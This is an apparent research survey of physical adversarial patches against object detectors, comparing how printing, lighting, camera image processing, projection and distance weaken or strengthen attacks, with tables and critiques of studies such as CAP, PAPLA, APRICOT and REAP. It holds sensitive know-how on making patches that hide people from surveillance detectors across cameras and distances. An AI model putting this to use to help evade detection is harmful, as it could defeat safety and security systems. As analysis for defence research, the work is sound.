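Yoshimura and colleagues tested whether more realistic changes improve detection by training detectors to find people in very dark, high-contrast or shaken pictures. With a simple tone curve, changing colour and blur in the finished pictures gave an average precision of 20.4%. Making the changes to the raw data gave 43.3%, and adding realistic noise raised this to 45.3%.

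They describe this as a doubling of accuracy, but much of the gain may come from the ranges they used. With this simple tone curve, multiplying the raw data has the same effect as multiplying the finished picture if the ranges match. They had tuned the range for finished pictures on a different ISP, where factors from 0.1 to 10 worked best. With the simple curve, multiplying the finished picture by 10 corresponds to a 100,000-fold change in light. When they made the changes after the more elaborate ISP, average precision was 46.8%, close to the 48.3% of their best raw-data method. More realistic augmentation therefore seems to help, but by much less than a factor of two. These experiments also trained detectors, not patches.

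### A printed patch under a changing lamp

In *Breaking the Illusion*, Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024) compared changes in real light with digital edits. They set up one indoor scene with a bottle, a cup, a potted plant in a vase, a spoon, a tennis racket and a picture of a person. In most tests, they placed a patch beside the objects. It was made with Lee and Kolter's method for YOLOv3 and printed on ordinary paper. They also pasted the original patch file into pictures of the scene and edited the pictures to imitate each physical change. They repeated the brightness and colour tests with a second webcam.

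In the brightness test, the room's light ranged from 4 to 61 lux, about 3.9 stops, and the exposure time was fixed so that the camera could not compensate. Dimming the light weakened the printed patch only slightly. But when the light was bright enough for the picture to clip, the patch stopped working, and mAP rose to the level of the scene without a patch. The digital patch worked about equally well over the whole range.

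Clipping is a plausible cause, but may not be the only one. Schack and colleagues rescaled their light levels to match brightness values calculated from the pictures, which ranged from 68 to 243. In their workshop version, the examples of dim and bright light have values of 110 and 196. If these brightness values are average pixel values out of 255, as they appear to be, an edited picture at the top of the range must also clip heavily, yet the digital patch still worked there. The printed patch was also weaker to begin with, so it had less effect to lose. In a photograph taken in normal daylight, its colours were less saturated and its edges less sharp than in the file.

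The printed patch may have failed even though its optimisation included brightness changes. Schack and colleagues give only rotation as an example of the transformations used for this patch. But for printable patches, Lee and Kolter also multiplied brightness by a random factor of 0.4 to 1.6, which is 2.9 stops darker to 1.5 stops brighter. Schack and colleagues don't say whether they kept this setting. They calibrated the exposure at a brightness of 15 nits. If that corresponds to the 15 lux step in their tests, the light ranged from 1.9 stops darker to 2.0 stops brighter than at calibration. Lee and Kolter's range would then include all of the dimming but not the brightest light, which fits the result.

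The fixed exposure also makes the test harsher than many real situations. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) reports successful attacks with 30 printed patches filmed at five light levels with a phone, which normally adjusts its exposure. Still, overexposure occurs in practice, for example when a car leaves a tunnel. Bagley and colleagues also found that even their best printed patches remained sensitive to lighting.

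Schack and colleagues also tested a patch placed on the objects. It was made for YOLOv5 using Shrestha and colleagues' method, which includes random contrast, brightness and noise. The table gives the detector's confidence in each object, so a lower value means a stronger attack.

| Condition | Person | Potted plant | Bottle | Tennis racket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal light, no patch | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
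| 6 lux, with patch | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0 |
| 15 lux, with patch | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0 | 0.38 |
| 35 lux, with patch | 0.04 | 0.53 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 61 lux, with patch | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.71 |

Brighter light strengthened the attack on the person and the bottle, weakened it on the tennis racket and made little difference to the plant until the brightest setting. Schack and colleagues suggest that this patch clipped less because it had fewer bright spots, but that doesn't explain why the attack on the tennis racket weakened. They don't report scores without a patch at each light level, so some of these changes may come from the light itself. Even within this one scene, the results don't support a general conclusion that patches fail in bright light.

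### Coloured light and rotation

With the printed patch in view, YOLOv3 had an mAP of 0.40 under a coloured lamp but only 0.14 in the best digital imitation of that light, so the digital test greatly overstated the patch's effect. Schack and colleagues report this as a discrepancy of 64%, which is the difference between the two values as a share of the physical one, not a 64% loss in the patch's effect.

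They imitated the lamp by training a small neural network to choose brightness, contrast, hue and saturation settings that would make an ordinary picture of the scene match one taken under the lamp. Imitating a single coloured lamp required changing all four settings, and the pictures still matched poorly. But the network had only 23 training images, so a better imitation may be possible. The comparison also includes the effect of printing, because the digital test used the original patch file, which has stronger colours than the printed patch. The 64% is therefore the combined result of the lamp, the printer and an imperfect imitation.

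The printed and digital patches also responded differently when the hue of the light varied across the whole colour wheel. The printed patch beside the objects failed at hues between about 200 and 300 degrees, from blue to magenta. The digital patch was only slightly less effective at some hues, and these were between 150 and 200 degrees. Schack and colleagues suggest that the detector's training pictures contained too little red and violet. The lamp's brightness also changed with its colour, so hue may not be the only cause.

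Rotation affected the printed and digital patches much more similarly than lighting did. Both still worked when tilted up to about 40 degrees away from the camera, but lost their effect when turned more than 20 degrees in the plane of the picture. Enlarging the patch strengthened it in both settings, although the digital patch was stronger throughout. The similarity makes sense because researchers can measure an angle or a size in the picture and apply the same value digitally. To reproduce the effect of a lamp, they would need to know the light's spectrum, how each ink reflects it and how the camera processes the result.

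These findings come from one indoor scene and two older detectors, which Schack and colleagues chose because programs for making patches against them already existed. *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks* (Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to be careful with results from a single set-up. The study tested ordinary classification models, without any attack, on printed pictures photographed under different lights. An earlier benchmark, *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024), replaced digital edits with 202,000 real photographs taken under varied light and camera settings.

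Yuan and colleagues compared a later benchmark of this kind with four set-ups of their own, using the same 20 source pictures. With automatic exposure, accuracy was 28% on the benchmark's photographs and between 54% and 88% in their own set-ups. Print size and zoom accounted for much of the difference. A method that chose the exposure to suit the classifier beat automatic exposure by 21 percentage points on the benchmark, but did slightly worse than it in all four of their set-ups. Changing the camera, the print or the framing can therefore reverse a conclusion about light.

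Small samples are another problem. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) reports a simulated attack rate of 12.1%, but its physical tests could only establish that the real rate was no higher than 13.3%. These results don't show whether the simulated and real rates differ.

### Learning what a printer and a camera do

Jan, Messou and colleagues (2019) introduced D2P, the method that learns from printed and photographed pictures, in *Connecting the Digital and Physical World*. They used 200 pictures to train a network to imitate how a digital picture looks once printed and photographed. They trained a second network to distinguish the imitations from real photographs, which pushed the first to make them more realistic.

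D2P uses this network to convert the clean picture into an imitation photograph, then adds a faint adversarial pattern, optimised with EOT, to the whole picture. The pattern itself does not pass through the network. Jan and colleagues reasoned that a picture loses most of its detail the first time someone prints and photographs it, so a pattern designed for an already degraded picture should survive the real printing better.

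They tested this by repeatedly printing and photographing 30 pictures. Structural similarity to the original, which is 1 for identical pictures, fell to 0.69 after the first round and then to 0.54, 0.49 and 0.42. The first drop was the largest, which supports their reasoning. The average squared error supports it less well, because it rose almost as much in each of the second and third rounds as in the first.

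For the main test, Jan and colleagues altered 102 pictures so that a classifier would give each one the label it had originally ranked least likely. All the methods in the table succeeded on every digital picture. The researchers then printed the pictures and photographed them from the front under normal indoor light.

| Method | Printed pictures given the target label |
|---|---|
| Basic attack, no transformations | 0% |
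| RP2, which uses EOT and photographs of each clean print | 55% |
| EOT | 78% |
| D2P, version with the highest success rate | 91% |
| D2P, version with the more realistic imitation | 85% |
| Real photograph in place of the imitation | 84% |

D2P's advantage over EOT grew at oblique angles. When pictures were turned by 45 degrees, D2P succeeded on 62% of them and EOT on 33%. The advantage shrank with a better printer, and D2P succeeded on 97% of pictures seen from the front, compared with 91% for EOT.

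The last three rows of the table give reason to doubt that D2P works because it imitates the physical world well. The more realistic version did worse than the other, and a real photograph did no better than either. Jan and colleagues suggest that the network's distortions remove some features of the original object, which makes the picture easier to attack, so these errors may be part of why D2P works.

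The comparison also provides little evidence about photometric augmentation, because the EOT attack varied only size, rotation and position, not noise, brightness or contrast. The target was a classifier, and the attack changed the whole picture instead of adding a patch. D2P takes moderate effort, since one set of 200 printed pictures can be reused for many attacks.

### Optimising through a projector

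Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, avoid simulating the printer and the camera. They first measured how much less effective patches became when printed. They made digital patches for five objects using two existing attacks, one for YOLOv3 and one for Faster R-CNN. Pasted into pictures, the patches lowered the detectors' average confidence from 0.97 to 0.66. Printed as stickers on a professional printer costing about $35,000, they lowered it only to 0.90.

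Biton and colleagues attribute the loss partly to inaccurate printed colours, and report that 99.34% of pixels differed between the patch files and photographs of the prints. This figure counts even the smallest difference, so a high percentage doesn't imply large colour errors. Two photographs of an unchanged scene, taken 30 seconds apart, differed in 78% of their pixels on average. The 99.34% also includes differences caused by lighting, the camera and slight misalignment, as well as by printing.

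The PAPLA method projects a patch onto the object, films the scene, runs the detector on the footage and changes the patch to strengthen the attack. It then repeats the process with the new version. Backpropagation can't run through a projector and a lens, so the program presumably calculates the changes as if the filmed patch were the projected one. Even if those calculations are inexact, each new version is tested with the real surface, light and camera.

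The table gives YOLOv3's confidence in four objects. Biton and colleagues used a camera with two lenses, and for the two-lens results they took the higher confidence of the two views.

| Object | Printed, one lens | Projected, one lens | Printed, two lenses | Projected, two lenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| Model car | 0.96 | 0.16 | 0.98 | 0.59 |
| Potted plant | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
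| Cup | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.53 |

Through a single lens, the projected patches did far better than the printed ones. But the detector's confidence in the car, the plant and the cup rose considerably when it could also use the second lens, which is in a slightly different position. Optimising a patch in front of a real camera can evidently fit it closely to that camera's view.

These results don't show that augmentation would have failed to close the gap. Biton and colleagues used each attack's default settings for the printed patches, and don't say whether these included random changes of noise or brightness. A projector also brightens the object and its surroundings. The comparison object had nothing projected onto it, so some of the effect could come from the extra light rather than the pattern.

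In another experiment, they ran PAPLA on the model car under 81 combinations of projector, room light, distance and angle. The median fall in confidence was 13% at 100 lux, 11% at 200 lux and 9% at 400 lux, but these differences were not statistically significant. They conclude that PAPLA is robust to changes of light. But they optimised a new patch for each combination, so the experiment doesn't show whether a patch made at 100 lux would still work at 400 lux.

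Distance had a much larger effect. The median fall was under 1% at half a metre and 77% at 1.5 metres. Beyond 1.5 metres, the detector missed the car even without a patch, so PAPLA worked best where the detector was already close to failing.

The colour of the surface also mattered, because a projector can only add light and the surface reflects some colours more than others. The projected patch removed all of Faster R-CNN's confidence on white, light grey and yellow cups, but 46% on an orange cup and 45% on a blue one.

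Outdoors, PAPLA reduced YOLOv4's confidence in a parked car from 0.95 to 0. It reduced confidence in a stop sign from 0.95 to 0.39, so the detector still found the sign at a threshold of 0.25. Both scores fluctuated between rounds because the scene changed while the program was adjusting the patch.

PAPLA needs a clear line of sight and a solid object that stays still, and the projected light is conspicuous. Biton and colleagues consider printed patches better for moving or hollow objects. Someone designing a patch for a person walking past a surveillance camera would therefore still have to rely on simulated changes of light.

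## Does a patch that fools one camera fool another?

Someone who carries a patch past a surveillance camera usually doesn't know the camera's model. Even if two cameras feed the same detector, their image signal processors (ISPs) can produce different images of the same printed patch. A patch that fools the detector through one camera may therefore fail through the other, unless its optimisation accounted for the difference.

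### What an ISP does to a printed pattern

Each pixel of an ordinary colour sensor records only red, green or blue, so the camera's image signal processor (ISP) estimates the two missing colours from neighbouring pixels. Its other corrections also change how the printed pattern appears in the image.

Non-local means, a common denoising method, replaces each pixel with a weighted average of pixels whose surroundings resemble its own. Strong denoising may remove fine printed texture, because it can look much like sensor noise, but it preserves large areas of even colour.

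White balance usually depends on the whole picture, so the same patch can come out redder in front of a lawn than in front of a brick wall.

Colour correction mixes the three channels to compensate for the sensor's colour filters. One camera might calculate the new red value as 1.6 × red − 0.5 × green − 0.1 × blue, and another as 1.3 × red − 0.2 × green − 0.1 × blue. A reddish colour of (0.6, 0.3, 0.2) then gets a red value of 0.79 from the first camera and 0.70 from the second, but a grey of (0.4, 0.4, 0.4) keeps its red value of 0.4 in both. The usual brightness and contrast changes can't reproduce this difference, because they apply the same adjustment to every colour.

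The tone curve differs between cameras too, and some cameras use different curves in different parts of the picture.

*All You Need is RAW* (2021) explains that a camera's image signal processor (ISP) is proprietary and not differentiable, so an optimiser can't get gradients through it. Researchers instead train a neural network, called a proxy, to imitate the ISP, and backpropagate through the proxy.

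### Attacks tuned to a single ISP

Phan, Mannan and Heide (2021), in *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines*, showed how much an attack can depend on the image signal processor (ISP). They used a camera to capture photographs displayed on a monitor and added a faint pattern to each image's raw data. They then passed the altered data through four ISPs and gave the results to the same classifier. Two were hardware chips and two were simple programs. One program only filled in the missing colours, while the other also smoothed the picture.

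An ordinary pattern had to make the classifier output a chosen wrong label with one ISP. A selective pattern also had to leave the classifier's output unchanged with the other three.

| ISP used to make the pattern | Ordinary: success with that ISP | Ordinary: errors with the others | Selective: success with that ISP | Selective: errors with the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware chip A | 93.5% | 28.4% to 39.7% | 92.2% | 0% to 4.3% |
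| Hardware chip B | 94.4% | 14.5% to 34.3% | 93.8% | 0% to 4.8% |
| Program with smoothing | 97.3% | 18.9% to 94.3% | 97.3% | 0% to 4.7% |
| Program without smoothing | 98.2% | 23.3% to 40.4% | 98.2% | 0% to 4.8% |

An attack on the target ISP counted as a success only if it produced the chosen wrong label, whereas any wrong label counted as an error with the other ISPs. The patterns therefore transferred even less well than the table suggests.

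The 94.3% comes from patterns made for the ISP with smoothing and tested on the one without it. The figure was only 40.4% in the opposite direction. A pattern that survives smoothing probably works without it too, but smoothing removes part of a pattern that wasn't designed for it. At least for this pair, patterns transferred better when they were designed for the ISP that destroys more detail.

Phan and colleagues also applied the selective method to lenses. They showed the altered picture on the monitor, and it passed through the lens, the sensor and the ISP. About 90% of the patterns worked with the intended lens and fewer than 10% with another lens, although both cameras used the same ISP.

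These patterns were faint, each worked on a single picture, and they targeted a classifier. A printed patch changes the image much more, so it may depend less on the ISP. But the experiment shows that an attack can fail with one camera and still work with another, even if both use the same network.

### One patch for many cameras

In *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024) aimed to make a printed patch that hides people from detectors whatever the camera. Their method, CAP (Camera-Agnostic Patch), places a proxy for the camera's image signal processor (ISP) between the patch and the detector. They trained the proxy on 2,270 pairs of images generated from ordinary photographs with an open-source ISP simulator.

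The proxy has six settings. Wei and colleagues list them on their project page as gamma (the tone curve), the colour correction matrix, brightness and contrast, non-local means, spatial filtering, and hue and saturation. Each is scaled to the range 0 to 1.

The optimisation alternates between two tasks:

1. With the six settings fixed, the program changes the patch for 20 steps to make the detector's output as wrong as possible.
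2. With the patch fixed, it changes the six settings for 20 steps to make the detector's output as correct as possible.

This method searches for the worst-case ISP settings instead of sampling settings at random. If a patch fails only when all six settings are in the worst fifth of their ranges, independent random draws produce that combination about once in 16,000 tries.

The proxy has no separate control for white balance, and it processes only the patch before the program pastes it into a finished photograph. A real ISP processes the whole frame, so the surroundings can affect the patch's colours. Wei and colleagues also acknowledge that they don't simulate exposure time, aperture or the sensor's sensitivity setting. They didn't train the proxy on any of the six cameras they later used, which makes the printed test more convincing.

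### The printed test

Wei and colleagues tested six printed patches against YOLOv5, which had been further trained on INRIA photographs. They used two cameras and four phones to photograph a person carrying each patch, with a second person without a patch in the same scene. Each device took five pictures of each patch in each of four sessions, so each patch had 20 pictures per device and 120 in total.

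Three of the patches came from their own method: the full version, one without the ISP proxy, and one that kept the proxy but chose its settings at random instead of searching for the worst ones. The other three were random noise, the patch by Thys and colleagues, and a patch made with the method from *T-SEA* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2022). The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on each device.

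| Patch | Sony | Canon | iPhone | Redmi | Huawei | Samsung | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Thys and colleagues | 20% | 35% | 0% | 10% | 20% | 20% | 17.5% |
| T-SEA | 0% | 0% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.8% |
| CAP without the ISP proxy | 55% | 70% | 60% | 75% | 85% | 75% | 70.0% |
| CAP with random ISP settings | 75% | 65% | 70% | 70% | 80% | 50% | 68.3% |
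| CAP with worst-case ISP settings | 95% | 95% | 100% | 90% | 100% | 95% | 95.8% |

The random-noise patch never hid anyone from detection, so covering part of the body does not by itself explain the high success rates of the CAP patches. Many tests of printed patches lack this control.

Random ISP settings made little difference. The average fell from 70.0% to 68.3%, or two photographs out of 120, and the gap between the best and worst devices stayed at 30 percentage points. Worst-case settings raised the average by about 26 points over the version without the proxy and improved the result on every device.

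Wei and colleagues write that the version with random settings outperformed the one without the proxy and that the detector's confidence fluctuated less from device to device. They base this on example pictures, in which that version hid the person from two of the six devices, but the averages show no such advantage.

The implications for the usual noise, brightness and contrast augmentation are less clear, because the main paper describes the changes to the patch only as "scale, angle, etc." It uses the same phrase for the patch by Thys and colleagues, whose optimisation did include noise, brightness and contrast, so the "etc." may cover them here too. If it does, all three CAP patches already had the usual augmentation, and the test shows only that adding random ISP settings gave no further benefit. If it doesn't, the result is more direct evidence against random photometric variation.

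### How strong is the evidence?

With 120 photographs per patch, the test could easily have missed a modest benefit from random settings. If the photographs were independent, the 95% margin of error on the difference of −1.7 points would be about 12 points, so random settings could have helped by up to about 10 points or hurt by up to about 13. Each device took its photographs in groups of five, so they were not fully independent, and the true uncertainty is probably larger.

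Even if each group of five pictures counted as only one observation, the 26-point improvement from worst-case settings would exceed its margin of error, which would be roughly 20 points.

A more serious weakness is that the researchers printed only one patch per method. An optimiser that starts from different random colours can produce patches of different strength, and two prints can also differ. More photographs of the same three patches would not show whether worst-case search reliably produces better patches.

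The differences in success rate between cameras could be due to chance. The patch by Thys and colleagues succeeded in 7 of 20 pictures on the Canon and in none on the iPhone. If its true success rate were the same on all six devices, a standard chi-squared test gives a probability of about 9% for at least this much variation among them. Chance could explain the variation even more easily for the CAP patches without the proxy and with random settings. The confidence scores provide some further evidence that the cameras differ. In one matched scene with the version without the proxy, the person's score was 0.92 on the Redmi and less than 0.25 on the iPhone. But this is a single example, which the researchers chose to illustrate the problem.

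The digital results suggest that the full patch was stronger even without differences between cameras. On unprocessed pictures, YOLOv5 had an average precision (AP) of 52.8% with the patch optimised without the proxy, 45.5% with random settings and 37.7% with worst-case settings. The patch optimised without the proxy was the weakest, although it should have had the advantage because the test matched the conditions of its optimisation. Searching for bad settings may have kept the optimiser from stopping too early at a mediocre pattern. Some of the improvement in print could come from that rather than from the proxy's resemblance to real cameras.

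Other digital tests don't support the method's assumption that an ISP generally weakens a patch. Wei and colleagues compared eight attacks on unprocessed pictures and under four ISP settings. The ASR was higher with the ISP in 31 of the 32 combinations. Processing may make people harder to detect in general, which would explain part of the increase, since the ASR for random noise also rose, from 7.3% to between 8.5% and 14.9%.

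The version without the proxy reached 70.0%, against 17.5% for the patch by Thys and colleagues. This gap is twice as large as the gain from worst-case search. Neither patch uses an ISP model, so something else must explain the gap. It may be the detector, since the original patch targeted YOLOv2 and the main paper doesn't say whether the researchers optimised it again for YOLOv5. The 17.5% rate is therefore weak evidence about the augmentation Thys and colleagues used.

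### Why T-SEA scored well and hid almost nobody

In the digital comparison, T-SEA ranked first by AP but second by ASR. On unprocessed pictures, it lowered AP to 21.2%, compared with 37.7% for the full CAP patch, but its ASR was 44.5%, compared with 54.4% for CAP. When printed, the T-SEA patch hid the person in one of 120 photographs.

Huang and colleagues designed T-SEA to fool detectors the attacker cannot access, while optimising the patch on only one detector. Their program lowers the average confidence of that detector's boxes. They judged the result by mean average precision (mAP), treating the detector's own predictions on unpatched pictures as the correct answers.

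Wei and colleagues looked at the pictures and found that the T-SEA patch often made the detector draw several boxes on the same person. The extra boxes count as false detections, so AP can be very low even when the detector still detects a person in the right place.

The printed and digital tests used different scoring rules, so the fall from 44.5% to 0.8% doesn't show how much printing weakened the patch. In the digital test, a badly fitting box didn't count as a correct detection, so an attack could succeed even when the detector had responded to the person. In the printed test, the attack failed if the detector reported the person, even with a box around only half of the body. The confidence threshold also rose from 0.001 to 0.25, which should have made it easier to hide someone. For T-SEA, the stricter treatment of partial boxes evidently mattered more than the higher threshold, while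 the full CAP patch did much better in print than on the computer.

Printing may still have weakened the T-SEA patch. Huang and colleagues slightly vary the brightness, contrast and colour of the training photographs, but they do this before pasting in the patch, so these changes don't affect it. Their loss also has no term for printable colours. Their only physical evidence is one demonstration, in which they showed the patch on an iPad instead of printing it.

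They tested the photograph changes separately, along with small changes in size, cropping and rotation. The table gives mAP for patches optimised on YOLOv5, where a lower value means a stronger attack.

| Optimisation | YOLOv5 | Average of seven other detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 13.39% | 48.25% |
| With varied photographs | 18.47% | 42.42% |
| With random changes to the detector's layers | 12.54% | 39.40% |
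| With part of the patch greyed out at random | 6.80% | 32.54% |
| All three | 1.37% | 19.59% |

Varying the photographs made the patch weaker on its own detector and somewhat stronger on the others. Greying out a random square of the patch helped much more, both on its own detector and on the others, which fits the gains from block erasing in DePatch. The individual gains are uncertain, however, because the paper describes its starting point as an improved version of the patch by Thys and colleagues but elsewhere reports the same figures for the unimproved patch. Part of each gain could therefore come from a better learning-rate schedule and a smaller patch size during optimisation.

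The choice of measure still affects how researchers rank these attacks. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* reports a digital comparison in which T-SEA produced a lower mAP than CAP on six of eight detectors. From those figures alone, a reader would probably expect T-SEA to hide people better.

### Three defences against the patch

Wei and colleagues tested their patches against three defences. JPEG compression discards some of the picture's fine detail. SAC is a program that looks for patches and removes them. Adversarial training teaches the detector with correctly labelled pictures that contain patches. The table shows the results for the full CAP patch. The adversarial training used patches of the same kind.

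| Defence | AP without a patch | AP with the patch | ASR in print |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 37.7% | 95.8% |
| JPEG compression | 84.7% | 36.8% | 93.3% |
| SAC | 85.0% | 46.0% | 95.8% |
| Adversarial training | 84.6% | 96.3% | 0% |

SAC recovered some accuracy in the digital tests but had no effect on the results with printed patches. The success rates of the two weaker CAP patches also stayed exactly the same, so SAC probably failed to find the printed patches.

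JPEG compression is supposed to be a defence, but it raised the printed success rate from 70.0% to 90.8% for the version without the proxy and from 68.3% to 89.2% for the version with random settings. It barely changed the result for the full patch, so the advantage of worst-case search over no proxy shrank from 31 photographs to 3.

The paper doesn't explain this jump. Many of the people carrying the weaker patches may have scored just above the 0.25 threshold, so that a slight loss of detail hid them. This would also explain why compression hardly affected the digital results, which don't depend on that threshold. Whatever the cause, the benefit of worst-case search seems to depend heavily on how the camera system stores its pictures. Surveillance systems often compress video, so the benefit against them may be smaller than 26 points.

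Adversarial training stopped the full patch completely and lowered AP on people without a patch by less than one point. It also worked fairly well across the three versions. When the researchers trained the detector on one version and tested it on another, the printed patches succeeded in at most 10.8% of photographs.

The hardened detector found people more reliably with a patch (96.3% AP) than without one (84.6% AP). It had probably learned to treat the patch as a sign that a person was there. If so, it might report a person where there is only a patch on a wall. The published tests don't include a patch without a person, or a new patch optimised against the hardened detector.

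### Has anyone repeated the six-device test?

No independent group appears to have repeated the cross-camera test. *Challenging AI+Camera Systems with Physical Adversarial Attacks*, a preprint, describes the same kind of alternating optimisation and also reports tests on two cameras and four phones. It is probably another account of the same research, so it shouldn't count as a replication.

Later papers have taken up the idea without checking the result. *ISPCloak* (2026), which presents an attack on programs that recognise AI-generated pictures, describes CAP and a projector-based attack as methods that include a simulated ISP in the optimisation. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* compared T-SEA and CAP digitally, without a test across cameras.

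It is also unknown whether the patch would work when both the camera and the detector are unfamiliar. In the six-device test, the attacker knew the detector's parameters, so only the cameras were unfamiliar. In their presentation slides, Wei and colleagues list unfamiliar detectors, industrial cameras and a simulation of the lens as future work. Unfamiliar detectors could be a serious obstacle. Bagley and colleagues tested their own printed patches on detectors they had not used for the optimisation, but left out the results because the patches transferred too poorly.

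## How do printed patches perform outside the laboratory?

Light, distance, angle, detector and software can all weaken a patch at once outside the laboratory, and a single success rate doesn't separate their effects. In field tests that partly separate these effects, the largest losses come from distance and from detectors the attacker didn't optimise for. Light matters too, but none of the researchers who ran these tests both measured it and deliberately varied it.

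### A thousand photographs of printed patches

*APRICOT* contains 1,011 photographs of 60 printed patches. Twenty volunteers took the photographs with phones in the summer of 2019. Each volunteer received three patches, about 25 cm across, and photographed them in at least five public places, indoors and outdoors, from various distances and angles. The lighting varied naturally, and nobody measured it.

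The researchers had optimised each patch to make one of three detectors report an object that wasn't there, such as an apple or a suitcase. They varied the patch's position, size and rotation during optimisation, but describe no photometric augmentation. They ran the detectors first on ordinary pictures with the patches pasted in, then on the volunteers' photographs. The table gives the share of patches for which the detector reported the chosen object. "Small" patches cover less than 10% of the picture and "medium" ones 10% to 20%.

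| Detector | Digital, all sizes | Photographed, all sizes | Digital, small | Photographed, small | Digital, medium | Photographed, medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50% | 17% | 7% | 15% | 64% | 100% (9 photos) |
| SSD | 23% | 6% | 3% | 1% | 22% | 41% (22 photos) |
| RetinaNet | 39% | 3% | 5% | 1% | 48% | 38% (16 photos) |

On average, the photographed patches did about as well as digital patches in the same size classes. Their overall effect was at least two thirds smaller than that of the pasted digital patches, but they also covered less of the picture, typically about 2% compared with 5% to 25%. In the size classification, 94% of the photographs fall into the "small" class. Weighting the digital rates by the mix of sizes in the photographs gives 9% for Faster R-CNN, 6% for SSD and 8% for RetinaNet. The photographed patches reached 17%, 6% and 3%, respectively.

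Printing and natural light may still have weakened the patches, because small digital patches succeeded so rarely that a drop would be hard to see. A looser measure, which counts any false detection on the patch, can show a larger drop. For small patches, this rate fell from 80% when pasted digitally to 41% when photographed with Faster R-CNN as the detector, from 53% to 14% with SSD, and from 61% to 27% with RetinaNet. Size probably explains part of this drop too, since most of the photographed patches were smaller than any of the pasted ones. The detectors also often reported kites on the patches, perhaps just because of the bright colours. Checking this would require photographs of ordinary colourful prints as a control, which *APRICOT* lacks.

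A patch's angle affected the attack less than its size did. Faster R-CNN labeled 21% of its patches as the chosen object when they faced the camera and 16% when they were turned by 5 to 45 degrees. Only nine photographs of these patches show steeper angles, and the attack failed in all nine.

### What shrinking the patch leaves out

To optimise a patch for long distances, most methods only shrink it to match the size of a distant person. Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Full-Distance Evasion of Pedestrian Detectors in the Physical World* that the shrunken patch looks less like a real one as the distance grows. As a result, the optimiser works on a different pattern from the one the camera records.

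They replaced simple shrinking with a model of three effects. The first is haze, which mixes the colour of the patch with the colour of the sky:

colour at distance d = patch × e^(−βd) + sky × (1 − e^(−βd))

Here β is the rate at which the air scatters light. The formula has the same form as the usual contrast and brightness change, but the two values depend on distance and weather instead of being random. The second effect is blur from the camera's optical filter and sensor. A more distant object covers fewer pixels, so the program blurs the original pattern more widely before sampling it. The third is the camera's processing, which the model represents with eight filters for properties such as sharpness, contrast and colour temperature.

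The model has only 15 adjustable values. Cheng, Hu and colleagues fitted them by printing 45 pictures and photographing them from seven distances between 4 and 40 metres on five days, recording the colour of the sky each day. On pictures not used for fitting, the model's error stayed at about 0.11 at every distance, while the error from simply shrinking the picture rose from about 0.11 to 0.16. Removing the camera's filters from the model raised its average error to 0.12, removing the blur as well raised it to 0.13, and removing the haze too raised it to 0.14.

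The contribution of haze is surprisingly large. By a standard rule in meteorology, air with a visibility of 10 km removes less than 2% of the contrast over 40 metres. Unless the air was very hazy, the haze part of the model may include the effect of something else, such as stray light in the lens.

A second problem appeared once the simulation was more accurate. Only a patch's broad shapes remain visible at long range, and the shapes that work best there may not work best at short range. The researchers therefore optimised mainly for long distances first, then mainly for short ones, penalising changes to the broad shapes in the second stage. They also applied smaller pieces of the pattern at short range.

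The printed test used 72 by 50 cm posters, which people held while being photographed at seven distances from 3.5 to 41 metres. Repeating this with three people in three places gave about 630 pictures per poster. The target detector was YOLOv5, and the table gives the attack success rate (ASR) averaged over the seven distances.

| Printed pattern | ASR |
|---|---|
| Random coloured blocks | 5% |
| Earlier T-shirt method, original colour and noise augmentation | 22% |
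| Same method, augmentation 3 times as strong | 10% |
| Same method, augmentation 10 times as strong | 8% |
| Full-distance method without its two new parts | 22% |
| With the distance model | 65% |
| With the distance model and the two-range optimisation | 74% |

The three T-shirt patterns are the most direct printed test of how strong photometric augmentation should be. Stronger augmentation did not compensate for a poor model of distance, and at ten times the original strength the patch was barely better than random blocks. If the original noise was close to the usual ±0.1, noise ten times as strong could turn any pixel fully black or white.

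The test doesn't show whether the original augmentation helped, because every pattern was made with it. Some of the differences could also be due to chance. In a digital test without the two-range optimisation, two patches that differed only in their random starting colours reached 56% and 43%, a gap of 13 percentage points. The fall from 22% to 10% in print is slightly smaller than that gap. The rise from 22% to 65% is more than three times the gap, so the benefit of the distance model is much more certain.

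In a further test, the final patch succeeded in 39% of pictures at 5 metres and 41% at 9 metres, but in 93% to 98% between 15 and 28 metres. At 50 metres the rate was 100%, but YOLOv5 missed 98% of people at that distance even without a patch. The usual scoring rule, which counts a box as correct only if it overlaps the person by at least half, also overstates the success of some of these patterns. Clothes covered in a full-distance pattern reached 76% against YOLOv5 under this rule, but only 38% when the overlap requirement was dropped, because the detector had often drawn a small "person" box around a human-like shape in the pattern. With Deformable DETR and RetinaNet as the targets, dropping the requirement lowered the rate by only 3 to 6 percentage points.

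These attack tests did not control the lighting, and the people and places changed. Two other phones gave rates of 68% and 72%, a much smaller spread than some patches showed in the six-device test.

### How much the light takes away

To study light and perspective separately, Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2023), in *REAP*, used 14,651 real road signs in 8,433 street photographs. For each sign, they estimated the camera angle from the sign's outline and the lighting from its pixels. They then pasted in a patch with the same perspective and lighting:

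patch in the picture = α × patch + β

β is the value that 20% of the sign's pixels fall below, and α is the distance from there to the value that 80% fall below. Suppose these two values are 0.2 and 0.6 on a sign in the shade. Then α is 0.4 and β is 0.2, so a black patch pixel becomes 0.2 and a white one 0.6. The usual contrast range of 0.8 to 1.2 never produces such a dull patch.

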